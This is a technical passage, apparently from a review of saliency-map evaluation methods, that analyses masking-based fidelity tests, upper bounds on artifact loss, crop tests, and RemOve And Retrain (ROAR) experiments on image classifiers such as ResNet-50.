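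Sampling error adds further uncertainty that δ does not include. An image that the network classifies correctly before masking adds between 0 and 0.2 to the average in F(0.2), and one that it misclassifies before masking usually adds nothing. The standard deviation across images is therefore at most about 0.1. With 10,000 images, the standard error of F can reach 0.001, or 0.1 in the units of the table, which is as large as the gap. Two methods tested on the same images share much of this error, so the uncertainty in their difference is usually smaller. A tester can measure that uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test images and recalculating both intervals each time.

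Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equally good, either. The intervals allow one method to have no artifact loss while the other has the maximum. SmoothGrad and squared SmoothGrad start from the same noisy gradients, so such a large difference between them would be surprising. A more direct comparison subtracts each method's own borrowed-mask area:

F_I(1) − F_I(2) ≈ [F(1) − F^s(1)] − [F(2) − F^s(2)].

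This calculation relies on the same two approximations as δ. It estimates a difference, whereas δ gives a worst case, so it can favour one method even when the intervals overlap. The published tables do not contain F^s, so a reader can't do the calculation precisely for the two SmoothGrad variants.

#### A comparison with cropping

Brocki and Chung also checked their ranking with a test that masks nothing. They took the top 20% of pixels in each map, discarded the outliers at the edges, and cropped the image to the smallest rectangle around the rest. They then enlarged the crop to the full input size and recorded the network's score S_c for the class. With a for the rectangle's share of the image area, the result is

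s = log(a) − log(S_c),

and a lower value is better, because it means that a small part of the picture was enough to keep the class score high.

| | Area a | Class score S_c | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.813 | 0.617 | 0.275 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.808 | 0.617 | 0.269 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.712 | 0.619 | 0.140 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.586 | 0.610 | −0.040 |
| Random scores | 0.957 | 0.611 | 0.449 |

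As in the masking test, the two SmoothGrad variants rank highest and random scores rank lowest. But squared SmoothGrad is now clearly ahead of SmoothGrad. Brocki and Chung suggest that the two are equally good at finding the most relevant pixels, but that the squared variant concentrates better on the relevant region.

The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the class score hardly differs between the rows and the ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the rectangle. Given ImageNet's centre bias, any map that puts its top pixels near the middle would do well, even one unrelated to the network. The crop test avoids masking artifacts, but it mainly shows which maps are compact.

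### Choosing the masked fraction n

The upper bound gets looser as n grows. U is an area that accumulates from zero, so each further step of LIF masking adds to it as long as accuracy is below its original level. If the loss rose in proportion to the masked fraction, doubling n would quadruple the area. Between n = 0.2 and n = 0.4, δ grew by a factor of about four for vanilla gradient (from 0.4 to 1.7) and about five for SmoothGrad (from 0.2 to 1.0).

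F grew more slowly, by factors of 2.9 to 3.3 for the four saliency methods, because accuracy on their MIF curves was getting too low to fall much further. δ therefore rose from about 3% to 6% of F for SmoothGrad, and from 11% to 13% for vanilla gradient. The gap between the intervals for Integrated Gradients and vanilla gradient shrank slightly, from 0.7 to 0.6, although both areas roughly tripled.

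Much of the growth in δ may come from information loss rather than artifacts. LIF masking first covers sky and walls, but it eventually reaches pixels that the network uses. U_I then rises, and the bound includes all of it as possible artifact loss because the experiment can't separate it from U_A. Brocki and Chung found that U grew considerably beyond n = 0.4, which would make the intervals too wide to be useful.

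When n is very small, few predictions change, so sampling error may hide any difference between the methods. At n = 0.01, for example, the tester changes about 500 of the 50,176 pixels. The tester also learns little about the rest of the ranking. The best range for n therefore starts where the differences between methods exceed the sampling error and ends where the MIF curves stop falling faster than a control's. For the four methods on ResNet-50, this suggests an upper limit of n = 0.2, since none of their curves fell more steeply than the random curve after that.

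In a similar approach, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) masks breast MRI scans in steps of 5% and records the network's confidence at each step. It reports the area for the full curve and separately for the first 30% of the steps, which mask the highest-scoring regions. A short range like this also suits δ, because it ends before LIF masking has removed much useful information.

A tester should fix n before comparing methods, or choose it using images outside the comparison. Otherwise the tester could easily pick the value that makes a favoured method look best. Reporting the intervals over the whole range of n is better still. The accuracy curves up to n = 0.4 already contain the values for every smaller n, so the extra intervals can be calculated without running the network again. A result that holds throughout the range, such as the lead of Integrated Gradients over vanilla gradient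 at both published limits, deserves more confidence than one that appears at a single n.

### Use on newer models

No known paper calculates δ for a newer model. In later work, Brocki and Chung still use both masking orders but summarise the results with the area between the curves, F − U.

An early application was to lung scans. In *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a patient had received a contrast agent, which makes blood vessels stand out. Their F is the area between the two curves, so it is not comparable with the F in the table above. Using the absolute values of the scores, they found an area of 0.62 for squared SmoothGrad, 0.61 for SmoothGrad and 0 for random scores.

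An artifact bound would have been useful there because Brocki and colleagues replaced masked pixels in an unusual way. They set them to 0 in scans with the contrast agent and to 1 in scans without it, so that no trace of the correct answer remained. If 1 is the bright end of the scale, setting pixels to 1 also adds something that resembles the contrast agent. Accuracy may then fall because the masked scans contain evidence for the wrong answer, and that part of the fall counts as artifact loss in F = F_I + F_A.

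*Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) reports the area between the curves with 95% intervals. On a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on photographs of food, squared SmoothGrad scored 31.2 ± 0.8 and vanilla gradient 15.5 ± 0.8. These intervals are symmetric and describe how much the average might change with other test images. They are easy to confuse with the range from F − δ to F, but that range extends only below F and does not shrink when the tester adds images.

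The closest approach to a newer model is by Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*. They tested ten saliency methods on a vision transformer, using the blur with σ = 14 and citing the ResNet-50 work for that choice. They measured the class's raw score instead of accuracy, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that contain several objects. Three of the ten methods were variants of their own, called CDAM. Selected results were as follows:

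| | Area under MIF curve (lower is better) | Area under LIF curve (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth CDAM | 282 | 1110 | 827 |
| Grad-CAM | 300 | 944 | 643 |
| Integrated Gradients | 226 | 802 | 574 |
| SmoothGrad | 534 | 529 | −4 |

SmoothGrad, which ranked first on ResNet-50, ranked last of the ten, and its two curves were nearly identical. The change of network may not be the only reason, because the images and the measured output also differ between the two experiments. Still, neither the ranking nor the values of δ from ResNet-50 can be carried over to a transformer.

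Integrated Gradients had the best MIF result of all ten methods but only the eighth-best LIF result. Brocki and colleagues prefer the difference between the areas because a good MIF score may come from triggering artifacts, and δ can be used to examine whether that happened here. Smooth CDAM would be the natural reference because it had the largest LIF area and therefore the smallest loss. The borrowed-mask curves (MIF for Integrated Gradients and LIF for Smooth CDAM) are missing.

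For such a test, the tester should recalibrate the blur on the new network. This transformer's patches are 8 by 8 pixels, so if a map assigns one score to each patch, the tester should shift the masks in multiples of 8 pixels. Other shifts would move the masks off the patch borders and leave many patches partly masked. If the tester records class scores instead of accuracy, masking pixels that count against the class can raise the score, so U_I may be negative and U_A ≤ U no longer follows.

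Other recent work also records many of the necessary curves. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) reports the areas under the class probability for both masking orders, using the training set's median pixel value as the replacement. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) masks words in language model inputs in MIF, LIF and random order, and divides each result by the performance on the unmasked text. As explained above, the random order can't replace borrowed masks. Texts also differ in length, so a mask from one text generally won't fit another. One solution is to borrow masks only between texts with the same number of words and shift each mask by a random number of positions, wrapping any overflow around to the beginning.

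## What the upper bound assumes and how to test it

The upper bound δ depends on two approximations about borrowed masks. Brocki and Chung assume that two sets of borrowed masks remove equal amounts of information, and that a mask causes equally strong artifacts on its own image and on others. Neither assumption is exactly true, so it helps to give the errors names:

e1 = F_I^s − U_I^s(ref)

e2 = F_A − F_A^s

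e3 = U_A(ref) − U_A^s(ref)

Here e1 is the difference in information loss between the two sets of borrowed masks. The other two compare the artifacts of a mask on its own image with those on other images, with e2 for the tested method's MIF masks and e3 for the reference method's LIF masks. Putting them into the definition of Δ gives

Δ = e1 + (F_A − e2) − (U_A(ref) − e3).

Solving for F_A and using U_A(ref) ≤ U(ref) gives

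F_A ≤ U(ref) + Δ − e1 + e2 − e3.

The formula for δ sets all three errors to zero. The resulting δ can be too small if e1 is negative, e2 is positive or e3 is negative.

### When removing information helps the model

The step from U_A(ref) to U(ref) requires that U_I(ref) is not negative. Brocki and Chung assume this, and it seems natural that losing information should not help a model. But if a picture labelled "goldfish" also contains a cat, the network may answer "cat" until the tester blurs the cat. Such pictures have a negative information loss, which offsets part of the artifact loss in U. In the invented example, U was 0.005 and δ was 0.007. If U combines an artifact loss of 0.009 and an information loss of −0.004, the bound should be 0.011.

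One way to check the assumption is to look for LIF curves that rise above the original accuracy, but a curve that never rises is inconclusive. In later experiments, Brocki and Chung used signed maps, in which negative scores mark evidence against the predicted class, and LIF masking removed the pixels with negative scores first. The class score rose before falling in networks trained on partly masked images, but fell immediately in ordinary networks. They suspect that artifacts hid the gain in the ordinary networks, though they did not isolate that cause.

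Maps without negative scores did not produce the early rise, because their LIF masks start with pixels that hardly matter. The published experiment used such a map, squared SmoothGrad, as its reference, which is less risky than using a signed map.

Some test sets make a rise in accuracy impossible. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) includes only correctly classified images in its LIF test, so accuracy starts at 100%. It records the probability of the target class instead, which can still rise. With a mixed test set, the tester should count corrected and spoiled predictions separately. If masking corrects 1% of the images and spoils 3%, accuracy falls by 2 points, but the tester should use 3 for a cautious bound. Some corrections will happen by chance, since any disturbance can correct a prediction that was almost right. Borrowed masks give a rough estimate of how many.

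The upper bound, F_I ≤ F, needs the similar assumption that artifacts do not raise accuracy. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) point out in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* that a region filled with green can look like grass to the network, which makes "giraffe" more likely. For pictures of giraffes, F_A could then be negative and F_I larger than F. A tester can check for this by listing the classes whose accuracy rises under borrowed masks.

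#### Losses that depend on each other

F = F_I + F_A holds by definition, but the two parts can interact. Suppose a network can recognise a goldfish by its colour or by its outline. The MIF mask removes the colour, and the artifacts disturb the outline. Either change alone would be harmless, but together they make the network fail. Since removing the colour alone causes no loss, the whole loss counts as F_A. A borrowed mask may disturb the outline just as much, but it usually leaves enough of the colour that F^s hardly changes, which makes e2 positive.

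Redundant evidence of this kind is common enough that *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) lists it as a difficulty in testing saliency maps. A map may capture all the information that supports a class or only a minimal set of it, and the two kinds of map need different tests.

To check for interaction, a tester can mask 5% of the pixels with the map's own MIF mask and another 5% with a borrowed mask. If the combined loss is clearly larger than the sum of the losses from each mask alone, the effects are not independent. The fractions should be small because accuracy close to zero cannot fall much further, which would hide the interaction.

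### Whether borrowed masks remove equal information

Brocki and Chung justify this assumption by arguing that borrowed masks carry no meaningful information about which pixels matter in the present image. Both kinds of mask should therefore cover useful pixels equally often, but they may still remove different amounts of information.

For example, masks might cover 20% of each picture of a small goldfish. A compact mask in a random position hides the fish completely in about a fifth of the pictures and leaves it intact in most of the others. A scattered mask blurs about 20% of the fish's pixels in every picture, but nearly every blurred pixel has sharp neighbours, so the network may still recognise the fish each time. Although both masks cover the same number of fish pixels on average, the information loss could be close to 20 percentage points for the compact mask and zero for the scattered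 one.

The error matters most when the tested method has scattered MIF masks and the reference has compact LIF masks, which makes e1 negative and δ too small. This may happen when vanilla gradient is tested with squared SmoothGrad as the reference. If the shapes are reversed, δ is too large, which only makes the conclusion more cautious.

The MIF and LIF curves nearly coincided after Brocki and Chung shifted the masks. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because scattered masks may remove less information and also cause stronger artifacts, and these two differences can cancel in the total.

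The published results do not rule out a large error. The values at n = 0.2, multiplied by 100 as in the published tables, imply that U^s(ref) is about 1.5. The experiment does not separate this into information loss and artifact loss. If all of it is information loss, and the tested method's borrowed masks remove no information, e1 is −1.5. This is an extreme case, but the error would be several times as large in magnitude as δ for any of the four saliency methods.

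A tester can estimate e1 by interpolating the masked pixels from their neighbours. This removes most of the visible borders, so the remaining accuracy loss mostly reflects information that the neighbours do not supply. If accuracy falls by 1 point with borrowed MIF masks and by 6 points with borrowed LIF masks, the two sets of masks do not remove equal information. Interpolated pictures have artifacts of their own, so the result is only an estimate.

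Another check is to recalculate δ with each method as its own reference. This takes one additional LIF curve with borrowed masks for each method other than the original reference. The new δ will often be larger because the method's own U is larger, but a ranking that stays the same depends less on the choice of reference.

### Whether artifacts are equally strong on another image

Brocki and Chung consider it natural to assume that, averaged over many images, borrowed masks cause the same artifacts as a map's own masks. They reason that these artifacts, unlike adversarial changes optimised for a particular image, are not specific to one image. If so, a pattern of holes that disturbs the network on one image should disturb it about as much on another.

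This reasoning fits a regular pattern of holes better than it fits masks that follow the edges of objects. Blurring changes contours more than flat areas, so MIF masks that lie on contours alter their own image more than they alter other images, and e2 is positive. LIF masks that lie on flat areas such as sky and walls alter their own image less than other images, so e3 is negative. Both errors make δ too small, so they add up.

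I find e3 the more troubling of the two, because it affects the very quantity that makes δ tighter than a plain control. When Δ is positive,

δ = F^s − [U^s(ref) − U(ref)].

The derivation attributes all of the difference in brackets, about 1.3 in the published experiment, to information. But part of it may be artifact loss that the reference's LIF masks don't cause on their own images, because a blurred sky still looks like a sky. If half of the difference is artifact loss, δ is too small by about 0.65.

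There is also reason to expect stronger artifacts under MIF masking. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) uses only LIF masking for this reason, citing Srinivas and Fleuret. The bound can account for any extra artifacts only as far as borrowed MIF masks reproduce them.

#### Checks on the strength of artifacts

The quickest check, which doesn't require the network, is to calculate the average change in pixel value, |P − X|, over the masked pixels, once with each image's own mask and once with a borrowed one. If the change is twice as large with the images' own masks, the artifacts are unlikely to be equal.

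The tester can then build a stricter control by trying, say, 20 random shifts of each borrowed mask and keeping the one whose average pixel change is closest to that of the image's own mask. The selected masks will lie on contours more often and will probably remove more useful information, which raises F^s and makes F − F^s a more cautious estimate of the information loss.

Repeating the test with a flat colour also helps, because a shifted mask then adds new edges to the picture and e2 may have the opposite sign. If a result holds for both the blur and the flat colour, e2 is less likely to explain it.

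Masks may also differ in how much information they carry about the class. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* reports that earlier work by the same researchers found some class-relevant information in the maps from every saliency method they analysed, encoded in more complex ways than by tracing contours. A mask from a goldfish picture might therefore make the network slightly more likely to classify a dog as a goldfish. The tester can check for this by borrowing masks once from pictures of the same class and once from pictures of other classes, then comparing the curves. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates information in the mask from information in the remaining pixel values, a distinction that matters even more when the tester retrains the model.

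The most direct check uses data for which the relevant pixels are known. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) tests saliency maps by replacing the least important pixels with the dataset average. Poor accuracy could mean that the map is wrong or that the model performs poorly on masked images, so the paper repeats the test with ground-truth maps to rule out a wrong map.

A tester could extend this idea to the errors in δ by using pictures whose class depends only on a small pasted pattern and masking only the background. If the network ignores the background, any loss of accuracy would be artifact loss. The tester could then measure e3 by comparing own and borrowed LIF masks. However, a network trained on such simple pictures may react to masks differently from one trained on ImageNet.

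### Masks that create evidence for a wrong class

Some saliency methods search for a mask that changes the network's output, and Brocki and Chung's reasoning does not cover these masks. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) show how much such a search can change the output on CIFAR-10 pictures. They started with a picture of a ship and one of a bird. The network assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to the correct class for each picture, and at most 0.00001 to "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird.

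They then searched for masks that would support the wrong classes. To score a mask, they kept its highest-ranked pixels, turned the rest grey, and averaged the class probability over all numbers of kept pixels. This average is the area under an Insertion curve (AUC) that starts from grey. The score reached 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for "frog", although the search penalised abrupt changes in the mask. Masks made for the correct classes scored about 0.94 and 0.90.

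A high Insertion score is therefore not enough to show that the kept pixels caused the original prediction. The frog mask contained only real pixels from the bird picture, but their arrangement against the grey supported a class to which the network had given almost no probability.

The same search could also produce a mask that lowers accuracy under MIF masking. If shifted to another picture, the mask would probably lose much of its effect, because the search had adapted it to the original. F_A would then be much larger than F_A^s, and δ would not capture the difference. The frog result does not contradict the published δ values, which are for four gradient methods that involve no such search. However, it is a reason for a further check before applying the bound to optimised masks.

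Gupta and colleagues suggest such a check: generating a saliency map for a class to which the network assigns a low probability. In one ImageNet picture, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With a weak smoothness penalty, the mask for "desktop computer" raised that class's average probability to 0.29, more than twice the original value. With a penalty ten times as strong, it reached 0.15. Smoothness helps, but it does not always prevent the problem, as the frog mask shows.

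### Which conclusions survive the errors

A simpler bound avoids two of the three errors. If borrowed masks do not have a negative information loss, F_A^s is at most F^s, so

F_A ≤ F^s + e2 and F_I ≥ F − F^s − e2.

If e2 is set to zero, this is just subtracting a control. It gives wider intervals than δ, but it doesn't require equal information loss or a reference method, so e1 and e3 disappear.

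The published tables do not contain F^s, but their δ values imply that it is about 1.7 for vanilla gradient, 1.6 for Integrated Gradients and at most 1.5 for both SmoothGrad variants. The next table compares the gaps between the intervals at n = 0.2, multiplied by 100. A negative gap means the intervals overlap.

| Comparison | Gap using δ | Gap using F^s |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad over squared SmoothGrad | 0.1 | −1.2 |
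| Squared SmoothGrad over Integrated Gradients | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients over vanilla gradient | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Vanilla gradient over random scores | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad over vanilla gradient | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| SmoothGrad over vanilla gradient | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients over random scores | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Rounding in the published values can shift the last column by about 0.2.

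The gap of 0.1 between the SmoothGrad variants is about the size of a rounding error, so a tiny error could close it. The two gaps of 0.7 are only slightly more than the 0.65 that e3 alone could contribute in the case above. I think Integrated Gradients likely falls between vanilla gradient and the SmoothGrad variants, but this is not established.

SmoothGrad's lead over vanilla gradient is much safer. Their F values differ by 2.2, so SmoothGrad's artifact loss would have to exceed vanilla gradient's by that amount to cancel the lead. SmoothGrad's borrowed masks caused a total loss of at most 1.5, including information loss. Even if vanilla gradient's masks caused no artifact loss, SmoothGrad's own masks would need to cause an artifact loss almost 50% larger than that total.

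Vanilla gradient is barely distinguishable from random scores in the last column, but masks of the same kind on other images are a better comparison for deciding whether a map contains information about its image. Vanilla gradient's own masks caused a loss of 3.8, against about 1.7 for the masks on other images. If the map had not found useful pixels, only a very large e2 could explain that difference. The other three methods do even better in this comparison.

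At n = 0.4 the wider intervals for SmoothGrad and vanilla gradient overlap, because F^s has grown to about 6 or 7. This is another reason to prefer the smaller masked fraction.

These intervals don't include sampling error, which may be as large as the gap between the SmoothGrad variants. They also apply only to the blur used in the experiment, and Picard and colleagues found that the ranking can change depending on what replaces the masked pixels.

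### Cropping instead of masking

Brocki and Chung's crop test, described earlier, provides a check that does not depend on borrowed masks. It adapts a measure from Dabkowski and Gal, who defined it as

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p).

Here, a is the rectangle's share of the image area and p is the probability of the class. A lower s is better. The minimum of 0.05 keeps very small crops from making the score unstable. Dabkowski and Gal chose cropping because it avoids masked holes in the image, which could introduce adversarial artifacts.

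Brocki and Chung leave out the minimum and calculate s from the average area and average class score. Dabkowski and Gal's score for uncropped pictures equals the network's average value of −log(p), so they take the logarithm for each image before averaging. If a crop misses the object and the class probability falls to 0.001, −log(p) adds 6.9 to that image's s, but the low probability hardly changes an average class score over thousands of images. Brocki and Chung's version therefore penalises maps less if they usually crop well but occasionally miss the object.

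They also ran a version that selects every pixel whose score is at least 20% of the map's highest score, instead of the top 20% of pixels. The first four columns of numbers are for this threshold version, and the last repeats s for the top 20% of pixels.

| | Pixels selected | Area a | Class score | s, threshold | s, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 2.6% | 0.742 | 0.596 | 0.219 | 0.275 |
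| Integrated Gradients | 1.7% | 0.672 | 0.592 | 0.126 | 0.269 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.0% | 0.696 | 0.601 | 0.146 | 0.140 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.7% | 0.376 | 0.503 | −0.290 | −0.040 |
| Random scores | 80.0% | 0.991 | 0.599 | 0.502 | 0.449 |

With the threshold, all four methods again beat random scores, and both SmoothGrad variants beat vanilla gradient. Squared SmoothGrad leads SmoothGrad by even more than it does with the top 20%, though the masking test doesn't show this lead. The order of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients depends on how the tester selects the pixels. Integrated Gradients clearly beats vanilla gradient with the threshold, but by only 0.006 with the top 20%, where each value has a margin of 0.004.

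Beating random scores means little here. Random pixels are spread across the image, so the rectangle around them covers nearly all of it. In the top-20% version, the rectangle's area is 0.957, close to the 0.960 that remains after trimming 1% from each side (0.98 × 0.98). Any map whose top pixels cluster somewhere will produce a smaller rectangle.

Centre bias can have a large effect. Gupta and colleagues applied Dabkowski and Gal's measure to a blob in the centre of every picture, using ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes. The blob scored −0.97, better than Dabkowski and Gal's own saliency method at −0.85 and far better than gradient × input, which tied with random scores at −0.35. Gupta and colleagues attribute the result to centre bias.

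The measure can also penalise a correct map for being complete. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) gives the example of a dog whose face is enough for the classifier. A map that marks only the face gets a better score than one that marks the whole dog, even if the network uses the whole dog.

#### The change of scale

Cropping avoids holes and artificial borders, but it enlarges the object, although Brocki and Chung describe it as a way to avoid artifacts completely. Dabkowski and Gal's procedure also stretches the object because it resizes the crop without preserving its proportions. With the threshold, the average area corresponds to a magnification of about 1.6 in each direction for squared SmoothGrad and 1.2 for vanilla gradient.

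Enlarging a picture can help the network. Dabkowski and Gal found that GoogLeNet did slightly better on a central crop with half the area than on the full picture. The score s improved from 1.366 to 0.645, with 0.693 of the improvement due to the smaller area and 0.028 due to better recognition.

Resizing may also lower the class score. In Brocki and Chung's threshold test, crops based on random saliency scores removed less than 1% of the image area on average, yet the class score fell from 0.621 to 0.599. The small part of the border that was removed is unlikely to contain enough information to explain this drop, so resizing probably contributed to it.

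A control crop would deal with most of this. The tester moves each rectangle to a random position in the same picture, enlarges the new crop with the same magnification and stretch, and compares its class score with that of the original crop. The control works best for small rectangles, because one that covers three quarters of the picture has little room to move. A rectangle of the same size and shape in the centre tests for centre bias. If a map's crops score no higher than these central ones, the test gives no evidence that the map can locate what the network uses.

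## Retraining on masked images and information carried by the mask

All the bounds discussed so far are meant to measure how much masking disturbs a network that has never seen a masked image. Hooker and colleagues remove that disturbance with RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which trains a new network on images masked in the same way.

### How ROAR works

1. Train a network on the original images and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
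2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring fraction t of the pixels with an average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the masked training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
5. Train and test four more networks in the same way, because training runs differ by chance, and average the five results.

The tester repeats this for each saliency method and each value of t. Lower accuracy counts in favour of the map, and a random ranking is the control.

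Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), with t at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They compared 18 ways of scoring pixels. They also ran the reverse test, keep and retrain (KAR), which leaves only the highest-scoring pixels. The two tests required 540 modified datasets, and training five networks on each took 2,700 runs. Few testers can train that many networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* needed 120 runs for eight methods, so it reported ROAR only on the small images of CIFAR-10.

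With 90% of the pixels masked at random, a retrained network still classified 63.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.7% for unmasked pictures. Without retraining, accuracy under the same amount of random masking was 0.5%.

Most saliency methods did worse than random masking. The table gives percentage accuracy on Food 101 when a tenth of the pixels remained. ROAR uses the last column, where a good map should give low accuracy. VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps that SmoothGrad averages.

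| | Highest-scoring tenth kept (KAR) | Lowest-scoring tenth kept (ROAR, t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| Vanilla gradient | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 73.1 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 74.2 | 15.7 |

Accuracy on unmasked pictures was 84.5%. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did much better than random scores on all three datasets, while vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than random scores at every fraction. Guided Backprop, which blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network, also did worse than random scores from t = 30% upwards. At 10% it did slightly better on all three datasets, although Hooker and colleagues write that it did worse at every fraction.

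The pixels SmoothGrad ranked lowest were as useful to a new network as the pixels it ranked highest, and both were far more useful than a random tenth of the pixels. A map with no information about the picture could not produce this result, so "worse than random" describes SmoothGrad's result poorly.

### What retraining settles

The case for retraining is strong but limited. A grey patch is uninformative only to a network that has learned to ignore grey patches. The best evidence for this is the gap between 0.5% accuracy without retraining and 63.5% with it, because both tests used the same masking procedure. The masked pictures still contained enough information to identify most of the objects, so a collapse in accuracy without retraining doesn't prove that the information is gone. The retraining result also doesn't show that the original network kept all the information it used, since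 that network may have been unable to use what was left.

If accuracy is much lower even after retraining, the missing pixels must have carried information that the network could not learn to get elsewhere. The new network has seen thousands of pictures with the same kind of holes, so unfamiliarity can't explain an accuracy of 8.3%.

Sarpong and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of a saliency map, despite the computation it requires. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAR on CIFAR-10 to support a new method. When half the pixels were removed in the order given by that method, the retrained network's accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than for any competing map.

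### A retrained network can use what the original ignored

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one that produced the map. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes and two features. Feature 1 alone predicts the class with 90% accuracy, and feature 2 alone with 95%. The original model uses only feature 1, so a correct map marks feature 1 and a wrong map marks feature 2.

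| | Correct map: feature 1 masked | Wrong map: feature 2 masked |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original model | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a retrained model | 95% | 90% |

Without retraining, the correct map scores best, because the original model performs at chance once feature 1 is removed. After retraining, the new model uses feature 2, which the original ignored, and the wrong map scores better. ROAR has then measured what a model can learn from the remaining features. This is reasonable to ask about the data, but it doesn't measure fidelity, which concerns the original model.

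Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature has been removed. They argue that testing several values of t would reveal this as a sudden drop. Testing several values helps when the copies disappear together at some point in the ranking, but it doesn't identify which copy the original model used.

Their own artificial example raises the same difficulty. It has 16 features,

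x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

and the class depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain z. The noise η is in all 16. Hooker and colleagues ranked the 12 features without z as most important, which they call the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these features disappeared. With retraining, it held until 75% of the features were gone, and they take this as a success for ROAR.

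But the least-squares model in this example uses the other 12 features. They contain the shared noise, so the model can estimate η from them and subtract it from the four that contain z. Masking them therefore harms the original model, but a retrained model can cancel the noise using only the remaining four. ROAR correctly shows that the 12 features are dispensable after retraining, even though the original model relied on them.

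*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) illustrates the objection with an extreme example in which two features are independent coin tosses and the label equals feature 1. The original map marks feature 1 half the time and feature 2 the other half, depending on the model or the saliency method. A simple adjustment then makes every map mark feature 1. The adjusted map contains no information about the model, but its ROAR score improves because a model retrained without feature 1 always predicts the label no better than chance.

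### The conflict with tests that do not retrain

In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the paper that gives the bounds, Brocki and Chung (2022) state that their results contradict ROAR. All four of their methods beat random scores on the original network. Hooker and colleagues also saw their base methods do well without retraining, but distrusted that result because of artifacts. Brocki and Chung reply that their bound on artifact loss is too small to explain the lead over random scores.

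This defends their own result, but it doesn't explain why three of the four methods failed under ROAR. Redundant features could account for part of the difference, and another part probably comes from how the two groups ranked the pixels. Brocki and Chung summed the absolute values of the scores over the colour channels, so a strongly negative score counted as important. Hooker and colleagues kept the sign in their main comparison, so strongly negative pixels ranked last and were left unmasked. When they squared the scores of the three base methods, which removes the sign, all three did slightly better than random. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the size of the lead, which was clear for Brocki and Chung and slight for Hooker and colleagues.

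Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reach a similar diagnosis. They repeated ROAR with 90% of the pixels removed, on handwritten digits and two collections of small photographs, and again found vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients worse than random. They attribute this to information left in the negatively scored pixels, which can belong to the object itself. Suppose the network is undecided between "goldfish" and "carp", and an orange patch raises the raw score for goldfish by 1 and for carp by 2. The patch supports goldfish, but the probability of goldfish falls from 50% to 27%, so a map of that probability gives the patch a negative score. ROAR leaves the patch in the picture, where a new network can learn from it.

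They suggest ranking pixels by absolute value, or keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them. When the highest-scoring pixels were kept, Integrated Gradients came first in all three test cases, which they regard as the correct result because of the method's theory. This is weak evidence that the test works, since the test is meant to find out which method is right. They also used the same reference values for Integrated Gradients and for the masked pixels, which favours that method (see the section on replacements).

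Their CIFAR-10 results show the same puzzle as the Food 101 table. A new network reached 83.5% accuracy with the highest-scoring tenth of SmoothGrad's pixels, 84.2% with the lowest-scoring tenth, and 63.3% with a random tenth. High accuracy with the kept pixels therefore doesn't prove that the map ranked the important pixels highest.

Cai and colleagues also retrain only the last layer of the original model, which saves computation and keeps the retrained model closer to the original. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the epochs, this method is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The earlier layers can't learn to use new features, so redundancy matters less. The results were mixed. With 90% of the pixels masked by absolute value, none of the three maps lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy below the random control. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients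 was hardly distinguishable from random scores in either masking order.

### How a mask can give away the class

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, by Yao Rong, Tobias Leemann and colleagues, identifies mask leakage as another possible reason, besides negative scores and redundancy, why accuracy falls so little. The saliency map depends on the picture and on the class under study, so the outline of the masked area can reveal the class to a network trained on such outlines.

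They describe the problem with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the image after masking,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

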